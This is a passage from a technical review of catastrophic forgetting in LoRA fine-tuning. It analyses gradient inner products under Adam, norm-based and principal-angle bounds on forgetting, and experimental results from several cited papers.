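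*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) argues that low rank makes conflict more frequent because of lost capacity, not random projection. Random projection flips the sign of a small inner product equally easily in either direction.

The scale of A matters too. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) writes LoRA's update as the full gradient G plus a noise term, G(AᵀA − I). Kaiming-uniform initialisation gives A smaller entries, so this term almost cancels the gradient and learning is slow. The smaller entries also shrink the inner product without systematically changing its sign.

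Scale also complicates comparisons between ranks. If the entries of A have variance σ², the average inner product is s²rσ² times the full one. Ordinary LoRA sets s = α/r, where α is a user-chosen constant, so the factor is α²σ²/r and doubling the rank halves the average inner product. Rank-stabilised LoRA, a variant with s = α/√r, makes the factor α²σ², which does not depend on rank. A smaller inner product at a higher rank may therefore reflect only the scaling rule, and experiments are needed to determine whether lower rank means less forgetting.

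### The same model, a different inner product

Many pairs of factors give the same adapter. Multiplying A by a nonzero number c and dividing B by c leaves BA, and therefore every model output, unchanged. But it multiplies the first term of the adapter inner product by c² and divides the second by c².

In the two-input example, let A = (1, 0) and B = 1. The terms are +1 and −1, so the inner product is zero. With A = (2, 0) and B = ½, the terms are +4 and −¼, so the inner product is +3.75. With A = (½, 0) and B = 2, it is −3.75. All three adapters add (1, 0) to the original weights, but to first order, a gradient step leaves the old loss unchanged in the first case, lowers it in the second and raises it in the third.

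These differences are real, because gradient descent takes different steps from the three starting points. Yen, Si and colleagues (2024) prove in *LoRA Done RITE* that neither gradient descent nor Adam is invariant to this rescaling. The two parts of the weight update scale by c² and 1/c² under gradient descent, and by c and 1/c under Adam, because Adam removes the overall size of each factor's gradient. Yen, Si and colleagues also observed that in practice one factor often changes substantially while the other barely changes, which they attribute partly to the factors' unequal starting scales.

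When B = 0, the inner product has only one term, so multiplying A by a single number cannot change its sign, but rescaling A's rows separately can. If A has the two rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), it leaves the gradients unchanged, and the inner product in the example is 1 − 2 = −1. Doubling the first row makes it 4 − 2 = +2, although the rows still span the same subspace. The subspace alone therefore does not determine the sign of the inner product under gradient descent.

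Yen and colleagues show that an optimiser like Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, cannot be invariant to every such change of factors. Their optimiser, LoRA-RITE, uses small matrices instead and produces the same change in W for all equivalent factors, so the first-order change in the old loss is also the same.

### What Adam does to the inner product

For Adam, Yang and colleagues write the first-order change in the old loss as −η⟨g_old, m̂/(√v̂ + ε)⟩, where m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the new task's gradients and their squares, and ε is a small constant. The square root, addition and division are applied entry by entry. In LoRA, these are the entries of B and A rather than W.

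On the first step m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ its absolute value, so the update is almost exactly the sign of each entry. Malladi and colleagues use this sign rule to approximate the early part of training. For an adapter with B = 0 it gives

ΔL_old ≈ −ηs⟨G_old Aᵀ, sign(G_new Aᵀ)⟩.

The scaling factor s now appears once instead of twice, so doubling it doubles the change in the old loss rather than quadrupling it.

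Adam's rescaling can also reverse the sign of the inner product, as in the earlier toy model. Suppose W has two outputs and the adapter has rank 1, so B has two entries. Let the old gradient for B be (2, 1) and the new one (1, −3). Their inner product is 2 − 3 = −1, so the gradients conflict and a gradient descent step on the new loss would raise the old loss. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the new gradient, (1, −1). Their inner product with the old gradient is 2 − 1 = +1, so this step lowers the old loss.

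Under gradient descent, a step on the new task changes the old loss by as much as a step on the old task would change the new loss, to first order. Adam breaks this symmetry. In the example, a step on the old task would use the signs (1, 1), whose inner product with the new gradient is 1 − 3 = −2, so it would raise the new loss even though a step on the new task lowers the old loss.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) explains when such reversals can occur. Without momentum, Adam multiplies each entry's contribution to the inner product by a positive number. This preserves each contribution's sign but changes their relative weights, so the sum can change sign only if it contains both positive and negative contributions. *MAdam* (2026) gives a synthetic two-task example in which Adam's rescaling turns an update that should lower one task's loss into one that raises it. With momentum,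 individual contributions can also change sign, because a stored gradient can point the opposite way from the current one.

Adam also makes the second term matter sooner. After the first step the gradient for A is tiny, but Adam divides it by its typical size, so with the usual settings the second step moves A's entries by about 0.7η (unless the gradient is so small that ε matters). This contributes a change to W proportional to η², compared with η³ under gradient descent.

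Experiments on protecting old knowledge show that the update can differ greatly from the gradient. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports a test that removed the protected directions from each gradient before passing it to Adam. 69% of the final weight change still lay in those directions. With plain gradient descent, the share would have been zero, because each step is a multiple of the projected gradient. The paper's method instead projects Adam's finished update, which keeps the weight change entirely out of the protected directions.

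*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) identifies a related problem with methods that shrink the gradient in old-task directions. Smaller gradients make v̂ smaller, and because Adam divides by √v̂, the effective learning rate rises in just those directions. The paper compares the usual arrangement with one designed to avoid this problem. Manually equalizing the effective learning rates in old-task directions closed roughly 80% of the gap in forgetting between the two arrangements, which is good evidence that the learning rate caused most of the gap.

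### What to measure in a LoRA run

For a step that changes the factors by ΔB and ΔA, the first-order change in the old loss is

ΔL_old ≈ ⟨sG_old Aᵀ, ΔB⟩ + ⟨sBᵀG_old, ΔA⟩,

summed over all adapted matrices. The old gradients have to come from the current A and B, and ΔB and ΔA have to be the changes the optimiser actually makes, including momentum, clipping and weight decay. This takes one extra backward pass on old examples per measured step. Ordinary backpropagation returns the two adapter gradients directly, so nobody has to compute or store the full matrix G_old.

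In *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) use an equivalent check on the full weights. They approximate the change in the old loss by applying the adapter's total weight change to the old inputs and taking the inner product of the result with the old output gradients. Any B and A that produce the same weight change give the same answer. For a single step, this answer differs from the adapter formula only by the contribution of s·ΔB·ΔA.

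Forecasting before training is harder because Adam's averages do not exist yet. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *LESS*, which uses gradients to choose training examples that would improve a target skill. They first trained an adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, then compared the target examples' LoRA gradients with the Adam update that each candidate example would produce. Skipping this warm-up gave worse selections. They also used cosines instead of inner products, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the ranking. Cosines are sensible for choosing data, but they discard the magnitudes needed to predict a change in loss.

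Published measurements often include only some of these factors. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of human preferences, one after the other. At intervals during the second stage, they computed the cosine between the old and new gradients over the LoRA parameters. The gradients were nearly orthogonal, even though preferences learned in the first stage sometimes weakened considerably. In one case, the average margin by which the model favoured helpful answers, measured relative to the original model, fell by 69% after training on harmlessness.

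Bhandari and colleagues find little evidence that direct gradient opposition is the main cause of forgetting, and call their evidence suggestive. They measured the cosine between the old and new gradients in adapter coordinates at the current weights. But the inner product can be sizeable even when the cosine is near zero if the gradients are large, and the cosine depends on how the adapter's scale is split between B and A. The measurement also uses the new gradient rather than the applied update. Their result counts against strongly opposed gradients, but it does not rule out a substantial first-order contribution to the forgetting.

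## Upper bounds on forgetting and what they assume

Calculating the first-order change in the old loss requires the old-task gradient and the exact weight change. Computing the gradient requires old-task data, and the weight change is unknown before training. An upper bound replaces the missing information with its worst possible value, so it can cover every update of a given size but may be far above the actual change.

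### From an inner product to norms

If training changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the old loss changes to first order by ⟨G_old, ΔW⟩, where G_old is the old loss's gradient with respect to that matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. The strengths are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. Von Neumann's trace inequality uses only these strengths:

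⟨G_old, ΔW⟩ ≤ σ₁(G_old)σ₁(ΔW) + … + σ_ρ(G_old)σ_ρ(ΔW),

where ρ is the rank of ΔW. The directions have dropped out. The right-hand side is the worst case, in which the update's strongest piece lines up with the gradient's strongest piece, its second with the gradient's second, and so on.

Two better-known bounds also discard the individual singular values and keep one number per matrix. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖G_old‖_F‖ΔW‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral–nuclear inequality gives ‖G_old‖₂‖ΔW‖_*, where the spectral norm ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value and the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Both bounds are always at least as large as von Neumann's.

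Suppose G_old = diag(3, 1) and ΔW = diag(0, −0.1). The first-order change in the old loss is 3·0 + 1·(−0.1) = −0.1, a decrease. The update's only nonzero singular value is 0.1, so von Neumann's inequality and the spectral–nuclear inequality both allow an increase of up to 3·0.1 = 0.30. Cauchy–Schwarz allows up to √10·0.1 ≈ 0.32.

The bounds are as tight as possible given the information they use. The update diag(0.1, 0) has the same singular values as the one in the example and raises the old loss by exactly 0.30. An update proportional to G_old with a Frobenius norm of 0.1 raises it by 0.32. A bound would need some information about direction to rule out these outcomes, and bounds based on principal angles are meant to retain it.

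A bound that ignores direction cannot be used to predict which of several old tasks will get worse. For example, two old tasks with gradients diag(3, 1) and diag(3, −1) have the same singular values, so all three bounds are the same for both. But the update diag(0, −0.1) lowers the first task's loss by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.1. If the gradients were diag(1, 3) and diag(1, −3), the singular values would still be the same, but the changes would be −0.3 and +0.3.

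A norm bound can still limit the forgetting caused by a small update. If ‖G_old‖_F is at most 3.2 and the update's Frobenius norm is 0.001, the first-order increase in the old-task loss is at most 0.0032, whatever the new data are.

Low rank tightens the bound much further only if the old gradient, G_old, is spread over many directions. Von Neumann's inequality implies that a rank-ρ update changes the old loss by at most ‖ΔW‖_F times the square root of the sum of G_old's ρ largest squared singular values. If G_old had 4,096 equal singular values, that square root would be only about 4% of ‖G_old‖_F at rank 8. If a few singular values dominated, low rank would hardly tighten the bound.

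### Rank as a limit on the size of an update

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Take Only What You Need*, use rank differently, as a way to limit the norm itself. They bound the rise in the loss on any reference data by

‖G_old‖_F‖ΔW‖_F + (L/2)‖ΔW‖_F²,

where L is the smoothness constant, which limits the curvature. The proof takes the descent lemma and applies Cauchy–Schwarz to its first-order term.

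Because of the second term, this bounds the actual loss and not just its linear approximation. In the earlier two-parameter example, with L_old = ½(x² + 25y²), the first-order forecast was a fall of 0.01, but the old loss rose by 0.116. The old gradient has length 0.2, the step has length 0.112 and L is 25, so the bound allows a rise of 0.022 + 0.156 ≈ 0.179. The bound holds even though the inner product had the wrong sign, but most of it comes from the curvature term. For a neural network, L is generally unknown, and the proposition gives no value for it.

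To bring in rank, Lu and colleagues use the fact that a rank-ρ matrix has ρ nonzero singular values, none larger than its spectral norm. Its Frobenius norm is therefore at most √ρ times its spectral norm. Since the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms,

‖ΔW‖_F ≤ √ρ‖B‖₂‖A‖₂.

(Their scaling factor s is 1.) A lower rank tightens this limit only if ‖B‖₂ and ‖A‖₂ do not grow to compensate. Lu and colleagues found that this condition held when they trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a sequence of image-classification tasks. At ranks 1, 8 and 16, ‖A‖₂ averaged 0.759, 0.742 and 0.763, and ‖B‖₂ averaged 0.389 at each rank.

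The √ρ step was much looser. It allows ‖ΔW‖_F to grow fourfold from rank 1 to rank 16, but the measured norm grew only 1.8 times, from 4.21 to 7.44. The extra components must have been weaker than the strongest one, whereas the √ρ factor treats them all as equally strong.

CoDyRA starts each adapter at rank 16 and gives every rank-one component a learnable weight. Later in training, each step moves these weights slightly toward zero and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. This removes components that do little for the new task. After each task, the method merges the adapter into the model and discards the old data.

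CoDyRA caused far less forgetting than ordinary LoRA. On the CLIP sequence, average forgetting was 1.87% with CoDyRA and 14.86% with rank-16 LoRA. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks, it was 3.25% with CoDyRA and 18.50% with LoRA.

Rank alone cannot explain this. CoDyRA's adapters had an average effective rank of 8.3 but a norm of 3.22, lower than the 4.21 of rank-1 LoRA. Moving every weight toward zero also shrinks the surviving components, and Lu and colleagues attribute the method's success to the smaller updates. AdaLoRA and DyLoRA also adapt rank but have no penalty aimed at forgetting. In a matched comparison on a similar sequence, their accuracy on tasks the model had not yet trained on averaged only 59.1% and 60.6%, against 63.2% for CoDyRA and 61.8% for plain rank-16 LoRA.

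Lu and colleagues also varied rank on three datasets: textures, satellite images and flowers. They put adapters in different parts of CLIP and measured forgetting in percentage points, with three random seeds per setting.

| New dataset | Adapted part | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | Vision encoder | 14.78 | 15.45 | 18.43 |
| Textures | Text encoder | 3.52 | 2.04 | 1.98 |
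| Satellite images | Vision encoder | 4.24 | 4.32 | 6.95 |
| Satellite images | Text encoder | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Flowers | Vision encoder | 0.52 | 1.21 | 2.06 |
| Flowers | Text encoder | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

Forgetting rose with rank in the vision encoder on all three datasets, as the bound suggests, but fell with rank in the text encoder. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only limits how much forgetting can occur, but it shows that forgetting can fall while the bound rises.

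In another experiment, a penalty held the update's norm near 3.8 at every rank. Forgetting was highest at rank 1, where it reached 0.99 points, and ranged from −0.16 to 0.36 points at ranks 2 to 16. Rank-1 adapters also learned the new task worst. With the norm fixed, a lower rank can only reduce the worst case, so the extra forgetting must come from something the bound leaves out.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest gradient directions are the ones that different tasks share most. They computed each task's gradient on the pretrained model, kept only its largest singular components and measured the average absolute cosine between the resulting gradients of different tasks. The average was 0.0323 with one component, 0.0296 with eight and 0.0252 with all of them. The trend fits their explanation, but the differences are small.

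The same cosines show how loose the Cauchy–Schwarz bound can be. For a plain gradient step on one task, the first-order change in another task's loss is the bound multiplied by the cosine between the two tasks' gradients. At an average absolute cosine of 0.0252, the typical change is about one-fortieth of the bound and can be positive or negative. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound controls the size of the update and the number of directions it can use, but not its alignment with the old gradient.

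### Capping the norm directly

Limiting the norm of an update is a simpler way to keep it small than limiting its rank. Wang and colleagues limit the norm with NB-LoRA (norm-bounded low-rank adaptation). In their first-order estimate of forgetting, only the weight change depends on fine-tuning, so they argue that capping the norm of that change is a natural way to limit forgetting, particularly when the old data are unavailable.

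NB-LoRA writes the update as 2BSA, where S is a diagonal matrix of limits s₁, …, s_r. A transformation of the trainable parameters ensures that BᵀB + AAᵀ equals the identity matrix. With one-by-one matrices, this means that a² + b² = 1, so 2ab lies between −1 and 1 and the update 2sab lies between −s and s. In general, Wang and colleagues prove that each singular value of the update stays within the corresponding limit, and that the update can still equal any matrix within those limits. An ordinary optimiser can therefore train the adapter without exceeding the limits.

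Capping the nuclear, Frobenius or spectral norm of the adapter's update limits the first-order change in the old-task loss. With a cap of δ, the limit is δ‖G_old‖₂ for the nuclear norm, δ‖G_old‖_F for the Frobenius norm, and δ times the sum of the r largest singular values of G_old for the spectral norm. The spectral limit therefore grows with the adapter's rank, r.

Wang and colleagues tested forgetting by taking a vision transformer that classified ImageNet images with about 80% accuracy and fine-tuning it to read house numbers from street photographs. With LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA, ImageNet accuracy fell below 10%. With NB-LoRA, it stayed high, and the model read house numbers about as well as with the other methods. Stopping LoRA early would not have solved the problem, because ImageNet accuracy collapsed before the model had finished learning the new task.

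In the NB-LoRA experiments, the cap was γ times the pretrained matrix's nuclear norm, with values of γ from 0.1 to 1.6. Changing γ traded accuracy on the old task against accuracy on the new one. Several other methods produced updates more than ten times larger than NB-LoRA's.

This is good evidence that preventing very large updates can prevent severe forgetting. It is weaker evidence for the first-order argument, because an update with a tenth of the original matrix's nuclear norm may be too large for a linear approximation, and at γ = 1.6 the cap exceeds the norm of the original weights. VeRA, which learns only scaling vectors for fixed random matrices, also kept much of the old accuracy, so the cap isn't the only way to get this result, though NB-LoRA did better on both tasks. Most of the other methods, but not VeRA, were highly sensitive to rank, learning rate or training length, so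 the size of NB-LoRA's advantage over them depends on their settings.

### A case where the norm gives an exact answer

Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, derive an exact formula instead of a bound, but for a much simpler model, a linear classifier with LoRA and a penalty of (λ/2)(‖B‖_F² + ‖A‖_F²). For the main theorem, they assume that the new inputs are orthogonal to one another and to all the old inputs, that the new data cover every class equally, and that the adapter's rank is at least the number of classes.

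They measure forgetting by the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on any old example divided by the Frobenius norm of the classifier's weights. If the pretrained weights have norm n₀ and the adapter has norm n, the normalised margin on the old data falls by a fraction

1 − n₀/√(n₀² + n²).

An adapter with a tenth of the pretrained norm reduces the margin by 0.5%, and one of equal norm reduces it by 29%. A weaker penalty allows the adapter to grow, which raises the normalised margin on the new data and lowers it on the old data.

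But the classifier's behaviour on the old data doesn't change. The optimal adapter is a combination of new inputs, so it gives zero output on every old input and leaves the old loss, accuracy and ordinary margins unchanged. The normalised margin indicates how large a disturbance, relative to the classifier's weights, the classifier can withstand. It falls only because the weights in its denominator have grown, and this is not forgetting in the sense of a rise in old-task loss. In this model the inner product ⟨G_old, ΔW⟩ is zero, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is positive and grows with the adapter.

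The theorem also provides little information about low rank, because the rank is at least the number of classes and so doesn't restrict the solution. The penalty on B and A is equivalent to a penalty of λ‖BA‖_* on their product, so a nuclear-norm penalty limits the adapter instead, much as in NB-LoRA.

Xu and colleagues use the theory mainly to merge adapters trained on different tasks. Their rule, MaLoRA, scales each adapter by the ratio of the pretrained classifier's margin to the fine-tuned model's margin on that adapter's task, so weaker adapters get more weight. In practice they use average margins, because real classes rarely separate perfectly, and then tune one overall scale. Across six vision and language benchmarks, models merged with MaLoRA kept 93.32% of the accuracy of the individual fine-tuned models, against 92.87% to 93.15% for five other merging methods. The difference is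 small, and the comparison doesn't test the formula for forgetting.

### A bound that uses only the new loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, remove even the old gradient from the bound. For one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, they prove that

ΔL_old ≤ C₁η√L_new + C₂η²L_new,

where L_new is the loss on the current batch of new data. C₁ and C₂ are constants that stay the same throughout training.

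The proof first replaces the average change in log-probability over old examples with the largest change for any possible example. A Taylor expansion of that example's log-probability gives a first-order and a second-order term. The first-order term is at most η times the product of the lengths of the example's gradient and g_new, by Cauchy–Schwarz. Prashant and colleagues assume that inputs and weights are bounded and that activation functions are smooth, so constants G and H bound the example's gradient and curvature.

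The remaining step bounds ‖g_new‖ in terms of the new loss. At each token, the gradient is the difference between the model's probabilities p and the target probabilities q, multiplied by a matrix whose spectral norm is at most some constant M. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This divergence is never larger than the cross-entropy loss, so ‖g_new‖ ≤ M√(2L_new), and averaging over tokens and examples preserves the inequality. Substituting this bound gives C₁ = √2·GM and C₂ = HM².

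The result applies to every old task, including those nobody has data for, but it gives the same bound for all of them. It also loses information about the new gradient. If the target is a single correct token to which the model gives probability 0.5, the absolute differences between the predicted and target probabilities add up to 1, and Pinsker's inequality limits the sum to 1.18. At probability 0.99, they add up to 0.02 and the limit is 0.14, seven times as much. The forgetting bound therefore shrinks too slowly as the model learns its new data.

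Prashant and colleagues turn the bound into a learning-rate schedule called FINCH. Setting η = κ/√L_new, for some constant κ, keeps the first term the same at every step and makes the learning rate rise as the loss falls. In practice, they smooth the loss over recent batches, cap the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and choose its overall scale by a search.

The bound on total forgetting over T steps is proportional to Tκ because it adds up the worst case at every step, as if all the steps pushed the old loss in the same direction. The effects of steps in random directions largely cancel, and probabilistic inequalities such as Azuma's and Freedman's can account for this.

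The first term gives no reason to prefer this schedule to a constant learning rate, because some constant rate would give the same total if the losses followed the same course under both. Only the second-order terms would differ, because for a given total, the sum of (η√L_new)² is smallest when η√L_new is the same at every step.

The experiments also use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, while the theorem covers plain gradient descent. Prashant and colleagues list this as a limitation. The difference matters because Adam largely removes the gradient's overall size, so a high loss doesn't automatically produce a long step. If every step were proportional to η in length, the same argument would give a bound that depended only on η, and there would be no reason to lower the learning rate when the loss was high.

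FINCH nevertheless worked well. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on three kinds of material the models knew poorly: facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician. They measured forgetting as the average change in score on four general benchmarks. Each cell below gives the new-task score in percent, followed by the benchmark change in points. For Galician, the new-task score is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's language to the original model's, adjusted for ties.

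| Model and new task | Standard fine-tuning | Small learning rate | LoRA | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, author facts | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 82.3 / −7.4 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, author facts | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 51.7 / −2.1 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 53.3 / −2.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
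| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.5 / −13.4 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 97.0 / −6.1 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

Summed over the six settings, the benchmark changes total −61.9 points for standard fine-tuning and −3.9 for FINCH, a 93% smaller loss. FINCH also protected some abilities outside the four benchmarks. After Qwen3-4B learned the author facts, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 13.9 points lower with standard fine-tuning and 2.6 points lower with FINCH.

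These results show that the schedule is useful, but not that the bound is tight, and Prashant and colleagues do not claim that it is. Many schedules that start with small steps might work just as well. The theorem shows only that the constants C₁ and C₂ exist. Testing the bound would require finding their values and comparing the predicted and measured rise in old loss at each step.

Benchmark scores also measure something different from old-task loss. In the author-facts run with standard fine-tuning, the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers on an instruction-following test fell from 1,721 characters to 572. Prashant and colleagues suggest that part of the drop in score reflects this change in style rather than lost knowledge.

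They also limited the new gradient more directly by clipping its length. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.01 barely reduced Qwen3-4B's forgetting, from 9.6 points to 8.3. Limits of 0.001 and below reduced it further but badly hurt learning. This is not strong evidence against limiting step size, because Adam's rescaling undoes most of the clipping until the gradients are so small that the constant ε dominates the denominator of its update.

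### Different forgetting at similar norms

Part of FINCH's advantage may come from how Prashant and colleagues tuned the baselines. Except in the small-learning-rate runs, they selected each baseline's settings by new-task performance alone. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show that selecting settings this way can make standard fine-tuning look much more destructive than it needs to be.

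One experiment compared two settings of ordinary full fine-tuning for training Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The model trained with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings by new-task score alone, rather than by learning and retention together, raised the new-task score by 2.2 points and lowered retention by 7.1 points.

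Tuning didn't always remove the trade-off. On US bar exam questions, the best overall setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities. When Joshi and colleagues capped that loss at three points, the gain dropped to 7.3 points. In the FINCH experiments, the small learning rate came close to FINCH on Galician with Llama-3-8B but fell far behind it on the author facts. Better tuning would therefore probably narrow FINCH's advantage without eliminating it.

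Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that a developer could monitor without testing old abilities. They tracked the new-task loss and how far the weights had moved, in absolute and relative terms, using the sum of the absolute changes, the Euclidean length of the change and the largest single change. None of these differed noticeably between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that did not.

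The Euclidean length is the Frobenius norm used in the bounds of Lu and colleagues. The new-task loss is the main variable in FINCH's bound, although FINCH multiplies the square root of the loss by the learning rate, which did differ between runs. The finding covers full fine-tuning, and Joshi and colleagues leave low-rank adapters to future work. It doesn't contradict any of the bounds, because two runs can have the same upper bound on forgetting and still forget very different amounts. But a developer who monitored only the size of the update and the new-task loss could not have told which runs were losing old abilities.

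## Tests of subspace angle and adapter rank

Bounds based on principal angles keep some of the directional information that norm bounds discard. They compare the old task's gradient directions with the new task's and reduce the comparison to one or a few angles. One recent paper argues that the smallest of these angles, rather than the adapter's rank, governs how much a model forgets.

### What a principal angle measures

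A task's gradient subspace contains every weighted sum of the gradients that the task produces during training. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later principal angle is the smallest angle between two directions that are perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the overlap matrix U_oldᵀU_new, where the columns of U_old and U_new are perpendicular unit vectors that span the old and new tasks' subspaces.

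If θ_min is the smallest angle, then

|⟨g_old, g_new⟩| ≤ ‖g_old‖‖g_new‖cos θ_min.

This is tighter than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound whenever θ_min is above zero. At 90 degrees the inner product has to be zero.

A small angle is much less informative. Suppose the old gradient is (1, 0) and the new gradient is either (0.1, 0) or (−10, 0). All three lie on the same line, so the angle is zero either way. To first order, a step on the new task at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the old loss by 0.001 in the first case and raises it by 0.1 in the second. The angle does not reflect the sign or size of the inner product, because a subspace that contains a gradient also contains all its multiples, including negative ones.

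The smallest angle can also come from a direction that training hardly uses. If the old gradients span the x and y directions and the new ones span x and z, the smallest angle is zero, even if the average new gradient points almost entirely along z.

### Exact results in linear regression

Doan and colleagues' upper bound on forgetting is proportional to cos²θ_min. It also depends on the size of the old task's output gradients and on how much the model still has to learn about the new task. They conclude that closely aligned tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting.

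Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, dispute this. They study linear models with more parameters than the data can determine, train on each task until the error is zero, and assume that a single set of weights could solve every task. After two tasks, the squared error averaged over both is at most

½ · max cos²θ_i · sin²θ_i,

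where the maximum is over the nonzero principal angles and the data and the ideal weights have a fixed maximum scale. This limit is tight. It is zero at 90 degrees, approaches zero at small angles and peaks at 45 degrees.

After the first task, the weights still differ from the ideal ones by some error. When only one angle θ is nonzero, fitting the second task shrinks this error to at most cos θ of its length. A fraction sin θ of the remaining error points away from the first task's solutions and causes mistakes on that task.

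The assumption that the tasks are compatible matters most at small angles, because it rules out tasks that constrain the same directions but require different answers. Alternating between the two tasks for five cycles lowers the most harmful angle to about 18 degrees.

### A proposed law for LoRA

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes that forgetting follows

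F = α(1 − cos²θ_min) + β.

Since 1 − cos²θ_min equals sin²θ_min, a positive α means that forgetting is lowest when the subspaces share a direction and highest when they are orthogonal.

The accompanying theorem states the law as an upper bound and makes four assumptions:

- Each task's gradient subspace stays stable during training.
- Tasks interfere mainly with the tasks next to them in the sequence.
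- The loss is locally smooth.
- At large angles, the effective rank of the updates stops growing as the adapter's rank increases.

Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix substantially uses, based on how evenly its singular values are spread. Steele presents the last assumption as an experimental observation. In the theorem, α grows with the learning rate, the smoothness constant L and the squared length of the weight change Δ. The term β is at least zero and accounts for other causes of forgetting.

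The proof begins with a Taylor expansion and reaches

F ≤ ‖g_old‖‖Δ‖cos θ_min + (L/2)‖Δ‖².

The first term is zero when the subspaces are orthogonal, and the second doesn't depend on the angle. With ‖g_old‖ = 1, ‖Δ‖ = 0.1 and L = 2, the bound is 0.11 at 0 degrees and 0.01 at 90 degrees.

The next line of the proof replaces this expression, which falls as the angle grows, with the sin² law, which rises. The only justification is a limit on the length of the old gradient, which cannot turn a decreasing function of the angle into an increasing one. In this example, the new inequality would still hold if β were at least 0.11, but then β alone would be a sufficient bound at every angle and the sin² term would be unnecessary. The proof therefore supports a bound that falls as the angle grows, not the proposed law.

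Steele acknowledges that the positive sign of α looks paradoxical, and describes the law as a geometric form with coefficients fitted to data. Steele's explanation is that more diverse tasks, which have larger angles, were also harder and easier to forget. If that is right, the angle is a stand-in for difficulty, and the relation could disappear or reverse on tasks where angle and difficulty are unrelated.

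### How well the law fits

For the synthetic tests, Steele generated pairs of gradient matrices with chosen angles between their subspaces and added noise. Forgetting had a correlation of 0.994 with sin²θ_min, and the fitted line was F = 1.93·sin²θ_min − 0.07. The slightly negative intercept, β, conflicts with the theorem.

A larger problem is that the paper describes no network trained on these matrices and doesn't explain where their forgetting scores come from. Elsewhere it measures forgetting as a drop in accuracy, which cannot exceed 1, but the fitted line reaches 1.86 at 90 degrees. If the scores came from a formula that includes the angle, the formula itself would produce a high correlation. Task difficulty is also a poor explanation for the positive slope here, because Steele describes the synthetic tests as controlling for confounding factors.

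In the benchmark tests, Steele trained a vision transformer with LoRA on Split-CIFAR100, a sequence of ten image-classification tasks, and RoBERTa-base, a text model, on five language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Pairs of Split-CIFAR100 tasks with larger angles between them tended to show less forgetting (correlation −0.507). A layer-by-layer analysis gave an overall correlation of 0.525, with positive correlations in six of seven layers.

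Steele also attributes the negative result to difficulty. Tasks with similar pretrained representations have small angles and transfer more easily, which reduces forgetting. However, this would make forgetting rise with the angle, the opposite of the observed pattern.

The paper reports only eight to ten task pairs. With eight pairs, a correlation of −0.507 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.89 to 0.31. That excludes values near the synthetic result of 0.994, but the true correlation could still be positive or negative. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because pairs that share a task are not independent. The layers are not independent tests either, since they belong to the same models and share forgetting scores. Even if they were independent, at least six of seven correlations would be positive by chance about 6% of the time.

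More pairs would narrow the interval. A strong correlation across many varied pairs would make the angle useful for forecasting forgetting, but it wouldn't show that the angle causes forgetting, because the pairs also differ in difficulty, update size and position in the sequence.

Steele also compared ordinary LoRA with O-LoRA, which discourages overlap between a new adapter and earlier ones. Forgetting was 13.5% with LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA, not a significant difference (p = 0.73). Steele attributes this to the tasks already being nearly orthogonal, which left O-LoRA little to add. But the average angle was about 60 degrees with both methods, so the experiment hardly varied the angle. Nor is 60 degrees close to orthogonal, since its cosine of 0.5 allows an inner product of up to half the Cauchy–Schwarz limit.

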